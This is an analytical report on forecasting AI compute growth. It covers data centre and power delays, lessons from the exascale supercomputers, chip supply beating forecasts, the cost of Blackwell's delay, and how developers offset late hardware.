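Suppose a campus has a 24-month schedule, with the building and the power supply both due on the last day. Ansar and colleagues put the time to build a data center at 18 to 24 months. If the building's schedule slips by the 12 percent average overrun of Flyvbjerg's modular group, it is 2.9 months late. If the power supply's schedule slips by the 40 percent average cost overrun in the Boston University data, it is 9.6 months late. The Boston University projects finished almost two years late on average, but many of them, such as reactors and dams, take far longer to build than a data center's power supply. The probabilities in the table are assumptions that reproduce the average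 delays of 2.9 and 9.6 months.

If the two delays are independent, then for any number of months m:

chance the site is at most m months late = chance the building is × chance the power is

At six months, for example, the chance is 0.90 for the building and 0.55 for the power, so it is 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.495 for the site. Repeating this for each row and subtracting gives the last column.

| Delay | Building | Power supply | Whole site |
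|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 3 months | 25% | 20% | 18.8% |
| 6 months | 15% | 20% | 23.3% |
| 12 months | 10% | 25% | 30.5% |
| 24 months | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Average delay | 2.9 months | 9.6 months | 10.4 months |

A forecaster who put the whole site in the modular class would expect a delay of 2.9 months and a 10 percent chance of being at least a year late. The combined calculation gives 10.4 months and a 50 percent chance. If every site in a projection had this problem and planned compute were growing fourfold a year, a 2.9-month delay would reduce the projection by a factor of 1.4, and a 10.4-month delay would reduce it by a factor of 3.3.

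Treating the whole site as a megaproject gives an average delay of 9.6 months, which is nearly right because the building rarely finishes after the power supply. For the same reason, assuming that the two delays are independent makes little difference. If the same shortage of electricians delayed both the building and the power supply, the average delay would fall toward 9.6 months but no lower.

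The result is roughly consistent with Ansar's figures. In the example, 7.5 percent of sites open on time and the average overrun is 43 percent, compared with his 10 percent and 34 percent. The difference may mean that 40 percent is too high for the power supply, since that figure measures cost and the Boston University average includes reactors and dams. However, the researchers also found significant delays at gas plants, which many AI campuses are building.

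The schedule matters as much as the choice of class. Suppose the developer orders the power supply early enough that it is due a year before the building. A power delay of up to 12 months then doesn't hold up the opening, and a 24-month delay holds it up by 12 months. With the same probabilities, the site has a 40 percent chance of opening on time, and its average delay falls from 10.4 months to 4.7. The modular class, at 2.9 months, is now closer to that average than the megaproject class.

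A forecaster therefore needs to know when the power is due as well as who is supplying it. A site with a working grid connection or running generators belongs in the modular class. A site that still needs a plant, a pipeline or a long transmission line should get the megaproject delay, unless its schedule has enough slack to absorb it. The forecaster can use permits and satellite images to document which case applies.

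## What the delays to exascale supercomputers show

Exascale supercomputers are the closest finished precedent for a gigawatt AI campus. An exascale machine performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, or one exaflop, on 64-bit numbers, the high-precision format used in scientific simulations. Several governments pursued this milestone for more than a decade and published a series of target dates. In 2009 the US target was 2018. The first machine verified to pass one exaflop was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in May 2022.

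Late chips delayed one of the US exascale machines. But performance growth among leading supercomputers had also been slowing, and it slowed further after Frontier, so the earlier trend did not hold. Public budgets were a major cause of the slowdown, which limits how far the lesson applies to AI.

### A 20-megawatt budget

In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked engineers what it would take to build an exascale computer by 2015. Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led the study. That deadline allowed about half the time that the previous thousandfold increase had taken. DARPA also wanted the machine to fit in 500 racks and use no more than 20 megawatts.

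A machine that draws 20 megawatts and performs 10¹⁸ operations a second can use only 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Kogge (2011) explains in *The Tops in Flops* that circuits of the time used about 70 picojoules on the arithmetic alone. Engineers expected to cut that to between 5 and 10 within a decade, but fetching numbers from memory takes far more energy than calculating with them. The panel expected a conventional design in 2015 to use a total of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, so the machine would draw 1 to 10 gigawatts.

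The panel therefore designed a new system from scratch. Bill Dally, then at Stanford, designed a module with memory chips attached directly to each processor, and a full machine of these modules would have used 67 megawatts. That estimate relied on optimistic assumptions about how rarely a processor would need distant data. A later study put the figure at about 500 megawatts.

The panel concluded in 2008 that an exascale machine was not achievable by 2015. In the slides *Exascale Computing*, Kogge (2009) estimated that gradual improvement of existing designs would produce one in "at best 2020ish", which was a good forecast. Frontier now uses 24.6 megawatts to deliver 1.353 exaflops, or about 18 picojoules per operation, so engineers met DARPA's energy target roughly seven years late.

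### Targets that kept moving

The US Energy Department chose a later target date than DARPA. Its report *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, from a December 2009 workshop, gives the goal as exascale computers by 2018. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* adds that designers at the time had to keep the price under $200 million and power under 20 megawatts.

Al Geist of Oak Ridge later collected the successive US targets in Geist (2016), *Are Killer Apps Killing Exascale?*

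| Year | Target for exascale | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| 2013 | 2020 | 7 |
| 2016 | 2023 | 7 |

Over seven years, the target date for exascale slipped five years, from 2018 to 2023, or about 8.6 months for every year that passed. A forecaster who extended that pattern in 2016 would have expected exascale after 2030. But the slipping stopped once the government had committed to particular machines. Frontier beat the 2023 target, though it arrived more than three years later than the 2018 target.

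Some experts predicted the delay. In 2013 Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gave a talk on why exascale would not arrive by 2020. Simon was also an editor of the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. *Power-mad HPC fans told* (The Register, 2013) reported from an interview with him and Jack Dongarra, another TOP500 editor, that exascale was at least eight years away. Simon had also bet the head of Germany's Jülich supercomputing center $2,000 that no machine would pass one exaflop by November 2019, according to *Horst Simon* (Bashor, 2014).

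Simon argued that "straight line" extrapolation from the ranking no longer worked because power now limited the size of machines. He won the bet, although he underestimated how much efficiency would improve. He thought that recent gains came from a one-time switch to new kinds of processor and that the best machines still needed one to two megawatts per petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop). Frontier needs 0.018 megawatts per petaflop, at least 55 times less.

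### Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, began as a 180-petaflop machine due in 2018. Intel and Cray were to build it around Knights Hill, a processor that depended on Intel's delayed 10-nanometer manufacturing process. In October 2017, Feldman reported in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System* that the Energy Department was moving Aurora to 2021 and raising its speed to more than one exaflop. Feldman thought the chip was the most likely reason for the change, but he also suggested that Intel had prioritized its AI chips or had trouble with the network linking the processors.

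Measured against the trend in top supercomputer speeds, Aurora's new plan was only about four months behind the old one. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues found in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015) that the speed of the top-ranked machine had grown by a factor of 1.89 a year since 1993. At that rate, speed grows by a factor of 6.8 in three years, and the redesign raised Aurora's planned speed by a factor of at least 5.6.

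But the new plan also slipped. Argonne expected delivery in the first quarter of 2021 and full acceptance in early 2022. Aurora passed one exaflop in May 2024, scoring 1.012 exaflops. It draws 38.7 megawatts, three times the roughly 13 megawatts planned for the 2018 version.

Intel's problems did not affect Frontier or El Capitan, because both use AMD processors. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and supports the US nuclear weapons program. The table compares all three machines with the plans of 2017 and 2018, including those in Sarrao (2018), *Exascale Computing Project*.

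| Machine | Planned | Passed one exaflop | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Delivery early 2021, acceptance early 2022 | May 2024 | More than 2 years after planned acceptance |
| Frontier | 2021–22 | May 2022 | Within the planned range |
| El Capitan | 2023 | November 2024 | At least 10 months |

Part of El Capitan's slip comes from comparing its planned delivery with its completed installation. Its hardware started to arrive in the second half of 2023, as planned, but installing and tuning a machine of that size takes many months. The Energy Department's separate project to write exascale software allowed 12 months of contingency in case no suitable machine was ready. That was about enough for El Capitan, but Aurora needed more than twice as much.

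Aurora was supposed to be the first US exascale machine, but Frontier overtook it, so the country reached exascale in May 2022 instead of two years later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Achieve Exascale Computing* (2019) had called for a first machine in 2021 and a second, "with a different architecture", in 2022.

### Europe, Japan and China

France planned to install an exascale machine at its atomic energy agency in 2020, according to TOP500, but France still had none in the ranking by November 2026. Europe's first was JUPITER, at the Jülich center whose director had bet against Simon. JUPITER reached 1.000 exaflops in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) list, six years after the deadline for the bet.

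ADMIN Magazine's *The Road to End-of-Scale*, discussing the exascale race, reported that Japan was also committed to a new supercomputer by 2020. Japan met that date with Fugaku, but the machine reached 442 petaflops, less than half an exaflop. It reached 2 exaflops on a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic, so whether Japan met an exascale target in 2020 depends on the precision used.

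China's record is harder to establish because owners choose whether to submit their machines to the TOP500. IEEE Spectrum reported, in a passage that Scott quoted on a web forum, that China was aiming to reach exascale in 2020. Jon Peddie Research (2026) says that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, and that China had submitted no results since 2019. Until then, LineShine's speed had been claimed but not verified. Fortune (2026) describes LineShine, JUPITER and the three US machines as the only publicly verified exascale computers, so China may have had an earlier one that was not publicly verified.

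### Testing the old trend

Extending the old trend gives the date when exascale should have arrived. The fastest machine of June 2013, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 33.9 petaflops. Reaching 1,000 petaflops takes a 29.5-fold increase, and at 1.89 times a year that needs

log(29.5) ÷ log(1.89) = 5.3 years

which ends in October 2018. Tianhe-2 was somewhat ahead of the long-run trend. Starting instead from the fastest machine on the first list, in June 1993, gives the middle of 2019. Frontier was therefore about three to three and a half years behind the trend, a little less than its delay against the 2018 target.

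To tell whether a trend has shifted or broken, a forecaster has to check whether the delay relative to the old trend stayed the same afterward. The table starts from Tianhe-2 and shows when the old trend would have reached each later record.

| Date | Top machine | Petaflops | Old trend reaches this | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 442 | Mid-2017 | 3.4 |
| May 2022 | Frontier | 1,102 | December 2018 | 3.5 |
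| November 2025 | El Capitan | 1,809 | September 2019 | 6.2 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2,198 | January 2020 | 6.5 |

In May 2022 the trend seemed to have shifted later without slowing. The record had grown about 1.8 times a year since Fugaku, close to the old rate, so the gap had barely changed. Over the next four years the record only doubled, and the gap widened by three years. On the old trend, the fastest machine in June 2026 would have reached about 133 exaflops, 60 times the speed of LineShine.

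From Tianhe-2 in 2013 to Frontier, record supercomputer performance grew about 1.5 times a year instead of 1.89. Under the formula for recurring slips, this means every twelve months of planned progress took nearly twenty months. Even if an unreported Chinese machine had passed an exaflop a year before Frontier, growth from 2013 would have been only about 1.53 times a year.

The bottom of the ranking slowed first. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speed of the 500th machine grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and 1.55 after that, while the average for the whole list slowed only from about 2013. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the 500th machine went from 165 teraflops in 2015 to 2,857 teraflops in November 2026, which works out to a factor of about 1.28 a year. Anyone tracking only the fastest machine would have missed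 several years of warning. *Usable Exascale and Beyond Moore's Law* (Simon, 2014) described growth as "slowing measurably" over the previous five years.

Strohmaier and colleagues also found that growth slowed because buyers stopped building much larger machines, while chips improved about as fast as before. In a sample of new machines without accelerators such as GPUs, the speed of each processor kept growing 1.45 times a year. The number of processors per machine had grown 1.29 times a year until 2008, but then grew only 1.07 times a year. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives the slower rate of 1.55. Most of the recent record holders use accelerators, so the sample explains the slowdown across the list better than it explains the record.

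The slowdown since 2022 has a further cause. Only 27 new machines entered the ranking in November 2026, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the TOP500's explanation that growth has moved to AI data centers, whose owners have bought up scarce memory and other components. The ranking now understates how fast the world's largest computers are growing, because it omits most of the new capacity. This doesn't explain the break after 2013, which came well before the AI boom.

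### What applies to AI clusters

AI campuses face the same risk as Aurora, which depended on a single chip supplier, because a late generation of Nvidia chips would delay every campus designed for it. Frontier gave the United States a hedge against Aurora's delays, partly because Intel made its own processors while AMD, which supplied Frontier, bought from TSMC. AI developers have a weaker hedge because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC to make their chips.

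First-of-a-kind machines also deliver less than their specifications suggest. Aurora's score is 51 percent of its theoretical peak, compared with 66 percent for Frontier. AI clusters can lose performance in a similar way through lower utilization, so a forecast based on installed chips can be too high even after the chips are running.

The power limits on exascale supercomputers apply less directly to AI, because their 20-megawatt ceiling was a choice about cost. Kogge calculated in 2011 that enlarging Blue Waters, a supercomputer then under construction in Illinois, to one exaflop would take 1.5 gigawatts, which he called "absurd" because it would need a large nuclear plant next door. AI companies now build data centers at that scale. They mostly buy more electricity instead of waiting years for more efficient chips, as supercomputer designers did, so their power delays come from turbines,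 transformers and permits.

The largest difference between the exascale machines and AI clusters is money. Frontier and El Capitan each cost an estimated $600 million, three times the limit designers worked to in 2010, but xAI needed nearly $10 billion of hardware for the second phase of Colossus. The Energy Department bought all three US exascale machines. Geist describes it replacing its largest computers every four to five years, and Sarrao warned in 2018 that the next year's budget could cut the exascale project's funding by about a tenth. With a fixed schedule, the department has little reason to order early when chips improve. Several AI companies are competing to open the largest cluster, and they can raise more money if they expect it to pay off.

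Geist also asked whether politics, technology or the lack of a compelling application was delaying exascale. Scientists wanted the machines, but few businesses would pay for one. Unlike national laboratories, AI developers earn revenue from their chips, which gives them a reason to pay extra for speed.

Finally, to count as exascale, a machine had to reach the milestone on one benchmark, in 64-bit arithmetic. AI developers can use faster, low-precision arithmetic, and the choice of precision affects how machines rank. LineShine is first on the 64-bit benchmark but fourth on a mixed-precision one, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). AI developers can also split a training run across several sites, while a supercomputer has to run the benchmark as one machine.

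A forecaster could still use the exascale slowdown as a pessimistic case. If growth in AI compute slowed from fourfold a year in the same proportion as growth in the supercomputer record did between 2013 and 2022, it would fall to about 2.3 times a year. Supercomputer budgets barely grew in that period, so this case fits a future in which AI companies stop raising their spending better than one in which their hardware is only late. If spending leveled off, growth would fall toward the rate at which chips improve. That rate has been about 1.4 times a year for the chips in large AI training runs, close to the 1.45 that Strohmaier and colleagues measured for supercomputer processors.

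## Allowing for chip supply that arrives late or beats forecasts

An adjustment for delay has to allow for chip supply that exceeds the forecast as well as supply that falls short. Most exascale supercomputers arrived after their target dates, so a forecaster who studied only them would always adjust a projection downward. But since 2023, the supply of AI chips has repeatedly exceeded what manufacturers promised and analysts expected, even though one important generation, Nvidia's Blackwell, was late.

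### Forecasts that proved too low

Nvidia's data center revenue grew from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. Even short-term forecasts lagged behind this growth. NVIDIA (2025) reported total revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025 and forecast $65.0 billion for the next one, a rise of 14 percent. Extending that pace for a year would have given about $96 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia reached $96 billion one quarter earlier and took in $115.8 billion in the following quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

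Analysts had expected about $108.9 billion for that October quarter, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*, so they were 6 percent too low. Nvidia's revenue was growing 20 percent a quarter, so their error was equal to about one month of growth. Forecasting only one quarter ahead is relatively easy, though. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so most of the chips Nvidia sells in a quarter are already in production when the quarter begins. Companies also tend to issue forecasts that they expect to beat.

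Longer-range forecasts missed by more. In January 2026, the research firm TechInsights predicted in *Narrative* (2026) that the market for AI processors would pass $500 billion by 2028, a year earlier than it had previously forecast. By October 2026, Nvidia's data center sales were running at $430 billion a year. Networking equipment has made up 15 to 20 percent of those sales, which leaves roughly $350 billion a year for chips and servers from Nvidia alone. Unless growth nearly stops, the market will probably pass $500 billion in 2027.

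TSMC's packaging plants, which join processors to their memory, provide a test that does not depend on prices. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of chip supply in 2030 relied partly on TSMC's promise to expand packaging capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. TSMC doesn't disclose this capacity, but Epoch AI has compiled industry estimates of how many wafers a month TSMC could package at the end of each year. The table compares these estimates with growth at the promised rate from the 2023 midpoint.

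| End of year | Promised path (wafers a month) | Estimated capacity | Midpoint ÷ promised path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | 13,000–16,000 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 23,200 | 35,000–40,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 37,100 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 59,400 | 90,000–110,000 (expected) | 1.7 |

TSMC reached the capacity promised for 2025 a year early, and by the end of 2025 it was about 16 months ahead. Its capacity grew 2.2-fold a year over those two years, faster than the annual doubling at the top of the range Epoch had assumed for chip production. The lead is now shrinking, and analysts expect growth of only about 43 percent in 2026.

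These forecasts were all too low because they underestimated the same surge in demand for AI, so they aren't independent evidence that chip forecasts run low. If that demand fell, chip forecasts could all turn out too high at once.

### How buyers got more chips than planned

Scarcity first showed up in chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 sold for about $31,000 in 2023, during a reported widespread shortage, and that the H100 and its upgrade, the H200, averaged about $26,000 in 2025. High prices gave suppliers a reason to increase output from existing plants by running extra shifts or converting lines that served other products.

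Manufacturers can substantially increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory by shifting production from ordinary computer memory, because high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips of the ordinary kind. At SK Hynix, one of the main suppliers, high-bandwidth memory rose from about 30 percent of memory revenue in the third quarter of 2024 to 40 percent in the fourth, according to Epoch AI. This shift doesn't increase the total supply of memory, so buyers of other computers get less.

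Buyers can also pay for new capacity directly. Prepayment moves the risk of overbuilding from the supplier to the customer and lets the supplier order machines sooner. Nvidia has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and is investing billions more at SPIL, another packaging company, according to Hardwareluxx. Kinsus, which makes substrates, the small circuit boards on which finished processors sit, plans to raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level.

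Investment expands the supply of packaging faster than the supply of processors because a packaging line is simpler to add than a leading-edge chip factory, which takes three to five years to build. Epoch AI's estimates of the three main inputs are consistent with this.

| Input | Start | End | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC packaging, wafers a month | 14,500 (end of 2023) | 70,000 (end of 2025) | 2.2 |
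| High-bandwidth memory, sales a quarter | $2.5 billion (early 2024) | $11.2 billion (late 2025) | 2.4 |
| Advanced processor wafers, a quarter | 466,000 (early 2024) | 1,085,000 (late 2025) | 1.6 |

The memory figure is in dollars, so part of its growth may come from higher prices. The wafer figure covers world output at the two most advanced chipmaking generations that AI chips use. Phones and personal computers use the same wafers, and AI companies can outbid phone and computer makers for a while. Once AI chips take most of the output, their growth will depend on new factories.

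A slowdown in packaging also doesn't necessarily slow compute by the same amount. TSMC's average packaging capacity should be about 58 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. If the compute sold each quarter is to grow 2.5-fold a year, another factor of about 1.6 has to come from elsewhere. Better chips can supply some of it by putting more computing power on each packaged wafer, and other packaging companies can supply some by adding wafers.

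### What Blackwell's delay cost

Blackwell, the successor to Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200), reached customers in late 2024. The calculation below assumes a delay of three months, a round figure, and estimates how much compute the world lost.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by chip and quarter. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The table leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China.

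| Quarter | Hopper (million H100-equivalents) | Blackwell (million) | Total (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Q4 2024 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Q1 2025 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 1.65 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.23 | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.13 | 2.24 | 2.37 |

If Blackwell had come a quarter sooner, each entry in its column would move up one row. By the end of 2024 Nvidia would have sold 1.82 million H100-equivalents of Blackwell instead of 0.51 million, a difference of 1.32 million. But customers who were waiting for Blackwell kept buying Hoppers. If the Hopper column also moves up a row, Nvidia sells 0.46 million fewer of them by the end of the year. The net loss is then

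1.32 million − 0.46 million = 0.86 million H100-equivalents

Epoch's estimates for all the chip designers it tracks add up to 6.9 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024, so an on-time Blackwell would have raised the total by about 12 percent. The total was roughly tripling each year, so the delay set it back by five to six weeks.

That is an upper limit, because it supposes that Nvidia could have obtained all its wafers, memory and packaging a quarter earlier too. A more cautious version keeps customers' spending in each quarter as it was and only moves the switch to Blackwell forward. At Epoch's prices, $1 billion bought about 40,000 H100-equivalents of Hopper or 68,000 of Blackwell. Blackwell took 30 percent of the money spent on the two generations in the last quarter of 2024 and 70 percent in the following quarter. If those shares had come one quarter earlier, about $15.7 billion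 would have gone to Blackwell instead of Hopper in the second half of 2024:

$15.7 billion × (68,000 − 40,000) per billion ≈ 0.44 million H100-equivalents

This is about 6 percent of the total, or three weeks of growth. In either version, a three-month delay in the most important chip of the period set world compute back by well under three months.

Nvidia then caught up, and Blackwell sales rose 2.6-fold between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025. The missing compute was never recovered, because the Hoppers that customers bought in the meantime were not replaced with Blackwells, but it mattered less as the total grew. In the cautious version, the gap widens to about 0.65 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, which is 4 percent of the 16.5 million sold by then, or about two weeks of growth.

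Epoch AI's model has Nvidia selling about 2.5 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, but Nvidia says it shipped 3 million, so the true catch-up was probably faster than these results suggest. The calculation also counts sales rather than installed systems, and early Blackwell systems were slow to install. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers put systems with the next generation, Rubin, into production in about one month, twice as fast as with Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Blackwell's extra month or so would add to the delay in sales.

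Some developers also lost more than others. A developer that had designed its next large cluster around Blackwell and could not use another chip might have lost the full three months. A forecaster should therefore deduct much less for a late chip when projecting the world's compute stock than when projecting that developer's largest training run.

### Capacity sold and capacity installed

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI chips that are easy to confuse. The first is about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch describes it as growth in total available computing capacity but fitted it to the amount sold in each quarter, using data that end in 2025. A later Epoch estimate puts growth in quarterly sales at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for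 H100s.

The 3.3-fold annual growth rate therefore averages a boom with the slower years that followed. Over four years, it implies a 119-fold rise in quarterly sales, while 2.5-fold annual growth implies a 39-fold rise. At these growth rates, a delay would have to last about a year to change the projection as much.

The compute stock responds to a change in sales with a lag. Epoch's estimates imply that the world bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, on top of the 6.9 million from earlier years. That almost tripled the stock to 20 million, even though sales themselves were already growing less than threefold. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the world buys another 33 million and the stock reaches 53 million:

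53 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 2.6

In 2027 the same growth in sales would bring the stock to about 135 million, a 2.5-fold increase. The stock keeps growing faster than sales for a year or two after a boom, so a forecaster looking only at the stock would notice a slowdown late. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which fits this path.

AI 2027 forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, starting from about 10 million in March 2025. That starting point is close to the 9.6 million total from Epoch's sales estimates. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, cumulative sales will reach 100 million by about September 2027, four months early. But chips take a quarter or two to go into service, so if the forecast counts only chips in service, it would be about right.

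Some finished chips wait even longer because of export restrictions. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China once the US government approved exports. They amount to about 3.5 percent of all the compute sold by then, but sales figures and counts of working chips would not include them.

Google's chips show how uneven growth can be from one quarter to the next. Broadcom, which arranges production of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google was moving to more powerful models. Nobody expects it to keep doubling every quarter, which would be sixteenfold growth in a year. A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated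 shipments of about 780,000 TPUs with 0.8 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips shipped therefore barely grew over that year, while their computing power grew about 2.5-fold. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI once raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent in a single revision, according to its list of changes.

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion in its third quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and it expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Customers' orders had pointed to this growth about a year earlier. SemiAnalysis says it told clients in August 2025 that TPU orders for 2026 had been revised sharply upward, and in September that Anthropic would want at least a million of the chips. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal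 in October. SemiAnalysis sells this information and was describing its own success, but orders placed a year ahead are a better guide than a trend line to whether supply will beat expectations.

The signs of slowing growth that Epoch noticed in 2026 came from a period when Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin. In the following quarter, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with $11 billion in Blackwell's first quarter. This is consistent with a temporary lull between chip generations, though one strong quarter isn't enough to confirm it.

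### The memory shortage

Packaging was the main worry in 2023 and 2024, but by late 2026 memory seems to have taken its place. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion in two quarters, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

The schedule of those commitments roughly shows how long Nvidia expects to need guaranteed supply. Nvidia plans to take $69 billion of supply by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and interim chief executive, said that demand still exceeded supply and that Nvidia might give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand. Neither the contracts nor her remarks indicate when the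 shortage will end. Nvidia evidently still expects to grow, since it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from about 70 percent to 75 percent, partly because it expects to secure extra capacity.

That forecast may not apply to the whole industry. A contract that reserves existing memory for Nvidia takes it from another chip designer, and increases world supply only if it leads the manufacturer to add capacity. Forecasters should look at who holds the contracts to project one company's share, and at new memory plants and converted lines to project the world stock.

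Expensive memory also makes revenue a poorer guide to compute. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on orders it had already accepted, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. It then plans to revise its prices. At Epoch's prices, a dollar spent on Blackwell bought 1.7 times as much compute as a dollar spent on Hopper, and the two generations launched about two years apart, which works out to 1.3-fold a year. With revenue growing 75 percent, that improvement would give

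1.75 × 1.3 ≈ 2.3

so Nvidia's sales of compute would grow about 2.3-fold. If prices rose 10 percent, the factor would be 2.1 for that year. Keeping world sales on their 2.5-fold trend would then require better value from Rubin than this, or faster growth at other designers such as Google.

### When to adjust upward and when downward

The direction of the adjustment depends on whether buyers can speed up the slowest step by paying more. If they can, supply may well arrive early, and the forecaster should give extra weight to outcomes above the plan. If the slowest step, such as building a leading-edge factory or remaking a faulty chip design, takes a fixed time, supply can be late but is rarely early, so the forecaster should lower the estimate.

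The table shows both cases for a plan in which compute grows 2.5-fold a year, using made-up probabilities. Arriving d years early multiplies supply by 2.5^d and arriving d years late divides it by the same factor, so chips that come three months early raise supply by 26 percent and chips that come nine months late halve it.

| Arrival | Money is the limit | A fixed physical step is the limit |
|---|---|---|
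| 3 months early | 40% | 0% |
| On time | 40% | 50% |
| 3 months late | 20% | 30% |
| 9 months late | 0% | 20% |
| Average supply compared with plan | 6% higher | 16% lower |

An upward adjustment makes sense only for a forecast that starts from manufacturers' plans, such as TSMC's promise of 60 percent growth a year. A trend line through past sales already includes the amounts by which supply beat forecasts from 2023 to 2025, so adjusting it upward would count them twice. Similarly, a trend through the opening dates of past clusters already includes ordinary delays.

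How far ahead the forecast looks also matters, because a production step whose capacity is fixed in the short run may be able to expand later. Buyers can do almost nothing to raise chip sales within the next two months, since those chips are already in packaging. Over a year or two they can pay to expand packaging and convert memory lines, but they still depend on processor factories that exist or are already under construction. A projection for 2031 can allow for factories that companies have not yet started building, if buyers are willing to pay for them years before the chips arrive.

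## How AI developers keep training compute growing when hardware is late

A developer whose new chips or power are late can still train a bigger model by running its existing hardware for longer, taking chips from other uses or renting them from someone else. Together these measures can make up for a delay of several months, and sometimes a year, but most work only once. A developer that doubles the length of its training run to cover one late cluster probably can't double it again for the next.

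### Longer training runs

Training for longer is the simplest response because it needs no new hardware. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that they stop being worth the wait at 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

That limit follows from two rates of progress. Algorithms improve about threefold a year, so the same amount of compute achieves three times as much a year later. Chips also provide about 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. Together, a dollar spent on training achieves about 4.05 times as much after a year's wait. If a model is due on a fixed date, starting a month earlier adds a month of computing but commits the developer to older chips and methods. The value of a run that lasts L months is then proportional to

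L ÷ 4.05^(L ÷ 12)

which is highest at 12 ÷ ln(4.05) = 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the best length would be under six months.

The last few months of a long training run add little to its value. Extending a run from four months to 8.6 more than doubles its FLOP, but by this formula it raises the run's value by only 26 percent. Extending it from six months to 8.6 raises the value by 6 percent. A developer that stretches its runs can therefore stay on the training-compute trend while its models fall behind what that trend would normally deliver.

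How much longer developers can make training runs depends on how long runs already are, and Epoch AI's figures are hard to reconcile. Its trend reaches the limit around 2027. But its joint study with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, describes many runs as lasting more than 100 days, and elsewhere Epoch cites reports of about two months. If run length grew 1.4-fold a year, 100-day runs would take almost three more years to reach the limit. The joint study projects growth of only 10 to 20 percent a year through 2030, because developers want short cycles between models.

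A forecaster who extends the past trend in training compute is already assuming that runs will keep getting longer. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop lengthening, or 4.1-fold if they lengthen by only 15 percent a year. Longer runs therefore make up for a hardware delay only if they lengthen by more than the usual 1.4-fold a year.

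### Taking chips from experiments and customers

The final training run uses a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the share at 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Similar calculations give 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain.

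In 2024, OpenAI spent 10 percent of its development compute budget on final training runs and the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. In principle, it could have made its final runs ten times larger without buying more chips by moving all of that compute to them. Chips moved from experiments would also perform more operations, because experiments leave them idle more often. But developers use the other work to find out which ideas are worth a full-scale run, so a developer that cuts it gets a larger model now and probably a worse one next time.

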